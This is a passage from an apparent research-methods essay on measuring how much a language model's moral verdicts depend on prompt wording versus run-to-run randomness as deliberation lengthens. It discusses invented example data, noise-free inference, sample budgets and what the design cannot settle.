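- Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 repeats of each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Chance within a model and prompt explained 11% and 34%. Some of the prompts gave quite different instructions, so these figures don't measure the effect of a mere rewording.
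- Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran each version of a question only once. They point out that their estimate of the prompt's effect therefore includes any randomness in the model and is only an upper limit.

All three concern single answers, so they correspond to one point on the curve.

### Following both parts as the runs get longer

If B and W both end up small, the runs have converged. A large B means the starting point has a lasting effect, and a large W means chance does. How B and W change with the length of deliberation shows whether one is replacing the other.

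In an invented data set for the full design, each endpoint counts as 1 if the model favours drawing lots and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the wording, the model initially favours drawing lots in 6 of the 20 starts and not in the other 14. Each round then has a 3% chance of reversing the run's verdict. A second data set is the same, except that reversals stop after round 4. The table gives the expected values.

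| Rounds | B, reversals continue | W, reversals continue | B, reversals stop | W, reversals stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.055 | 0.173 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.098 | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| 32 | 0.004 | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.098 |

Total disagreement hardly changes in either case. Two runs from different starts disagree 45% of the time after one round. After 32 rounds they disagree 50% of the time if reversals continue and 46% if they stop. But if reversals continue, the wording's share of the variance falls from 87% to 2%. Chance replaces the wording's influence, and longer deliberation still doesn't lead the runs to a single answer. If reversals stop, the wording accounts for 58% of the variance however long the runs continue.

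Views could plausibly stop changing early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, read out reasoning models' answers after every step. The models typically switched sharply from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut off reasoning on mathematics problems after each step and found that accuracy rose gradually. The two results are compatible, because an average over many problems can rise smoothly even if each answer changes suddenly. They suggest that a 32-round run of moral reflection may contain only a few rounds in which the view could still change.

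A large W can come from chance that keeps changing the verdict or from early luck that became permanent. To find out which, a researcher can copy each run at round 16 and continue the copies with new seeds. By round 32, two copies of the same run would disagree 43% of the time in the first data set and would always agree in the second.

### What noise-free runs and smaller perturbations add

If chance keeps changing the verdict, there are still two possible explanations. The process may merely accumulate noise, or it may amplify small differences of any kind, including those that noise creates. Removing the noise makes W zero, and B then helps to tell the explanations apart. If B is also close to zero in long runs, the noise caused the spread. If B rises to about the level W reached with noise, small differences in wording have the same effect as noise, which points to amplification.

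Several basins of attraction can produce a large B, as chaos can, so the researcher then compares the two sizes of rewording. A smaller perturbation delays the spread under chaos, but with several basins it usually lowers the final spread. Two sizes of rewording may be too similar to show this difference, but shifts in an open model's internal activations can cover a much wider range of sizes.

Noise-free runs have become easier to obtain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation at temperature 0 to servers processing requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's fix made 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model identical but cut output speed by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang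 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

However, besides removing noise, setting the temperature to 0 may make the model follow a line of reasoning it rarely takes in normal use. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that always choosing the most probable word can lock a long chain of reasoning into early choices that don't represent the model's usual range of answers.

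The software that LMSYS describes can also reproduce runs at higher temperatures from a fixed seed, so a researcher could instead use the same ten seeds for every start. Reusing random numbers this way works in a formal model, but less well for language models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that once a single word fragment differs, the rest of the text quickly diverges. The same random numbers then choose among different words, so reusing them is like drawing new ones.

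The same divergence limits what noise-free runs can show, because a small difference may grow in the model's text even if it doesn't grow in its moral view. To test the view directly, the researcher could change the stated position in a copied run and see whether the change lasts. If the model soon returns to its earlier position, its view has an attractor even though its text is unstable.

### The budget

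Using separate runs for each length takes 3,600 runs (20 starts × 10 repeats × 3 perturbation sizes × 6 lengths). The six lengths add up to 63 rounds, so the 600 combinations of start, repeat and size take 37,800 rounds in total. Following 600 runs to round 32 and questioning copies along the way takes 19,200 rounds. This is one-sixth as many runs but about half as many rounds, because the longest runs contain most of the rounds. The noise-free runs add little, because each start needs only one.

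Twenty starts with 10 repeats each give only a rough estimate of B. If B and W are equal and the endpoints follow a bell curve, the standard error of B is about 36% of its value. The same number of runs split into 100 starts with 2 repeats each would reduce this to 22%. But if B is only a tenth of W, the standard error is 66% with 20 starts and 10 repeats and 111% with 100 starts and 2 repeats. Many repeats are most useful when the effect of the wording is small compared with the noise. In the first invented data set, B is so small by round 32 that about one experiment in three would give a negative estimate of B.

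A pilot can show which situation applies. In the programming study, Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a useful estimate of how the variance divides. Adding a start also takes more work than adding a repeat, because someone has to check that each rewording keeps the meaning.

The larger weakness of the 3,600 runs is that they all concern one question. Huang made 1.35 million calls to models but based the confidence intervals on at most 18 dilemmas, because more calls about one dilemma provide no information about others. Messing similarly found that, with a fixed budget, estimates of the average score on a large multiple-choice test had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error when each question was asked three times as when the budget was spent first on new questions and then on new wordings.

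A better plan for moral reflection might therefore use 12 questions, with 10 starts per question and 3 repeats of each start at each perturbation size. Running all 1,080 to round 32 takes 34,560 rounds, slightly fewer than the separate runs on one question. If B and W are equal, the standard error of the average B across the 12 questions is about 18%. The confidence intervals and null models would use the methods described earlier.

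The questions should include both clear and balanced cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model was more likely to change its verdict after a rewording when its answers already varied between identical runs, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. An experiment with only balanced cases would overstate the spread for moral questions in general.

### What the design cannot settle

A curve that is flat from round 16 to round 32 may change later. Suppose that none of 200 runs reverses its verdict in those 16 rounds. Those 3,200 rounds without a reversal are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a reversal rate as high as about 0.09% per round. At that rate, 42% of the runs would have a different verdict after another 1,000 rounds. Adding a length of 64 rounds would help, but it would take slightly more rounds than the six shorter lengths combined.

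Very long runs also change the process. If each round adds 500 tokens, 32 rounds produce a record of 16,000 tokens, but 1,000 rounds produce 500,000, which may be more than the model can read at once. The researcher then has to drop the oldest rounds or replace them with a summary. A summary could reduce spread by leaving out accidental differences in phrasing, or increase it by leaving out an objection in some runs but not in others. The researcher could measure the effect of limiting memory in short runs, but could not compare a very long run with the same run without a memory limit.

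The design also can't show that a model reflects as a person would. Chandak and colleagues gave their 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The physicians disagreed widely, and in 24 cases neither option had more than 70% of their support. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. Each physician answered only once, so these results don't show that models are more stable than a person, but they do mean that reruns of one model can't stand in for the range of views among people.

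The results might not even apply to the next version of the same model. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.6 Sol, its most common recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

Researchers could make a partial comparison with people by randomly assigning them the different wordings and asking some of them to deliberate for longer. The differences between the groups' average answers would give an estimate of B at each length, which would show whether B rises or falls as it does in the model. Researchers could not isolate W in people, because chance within each person's reflection would be mixed with the differences between people.
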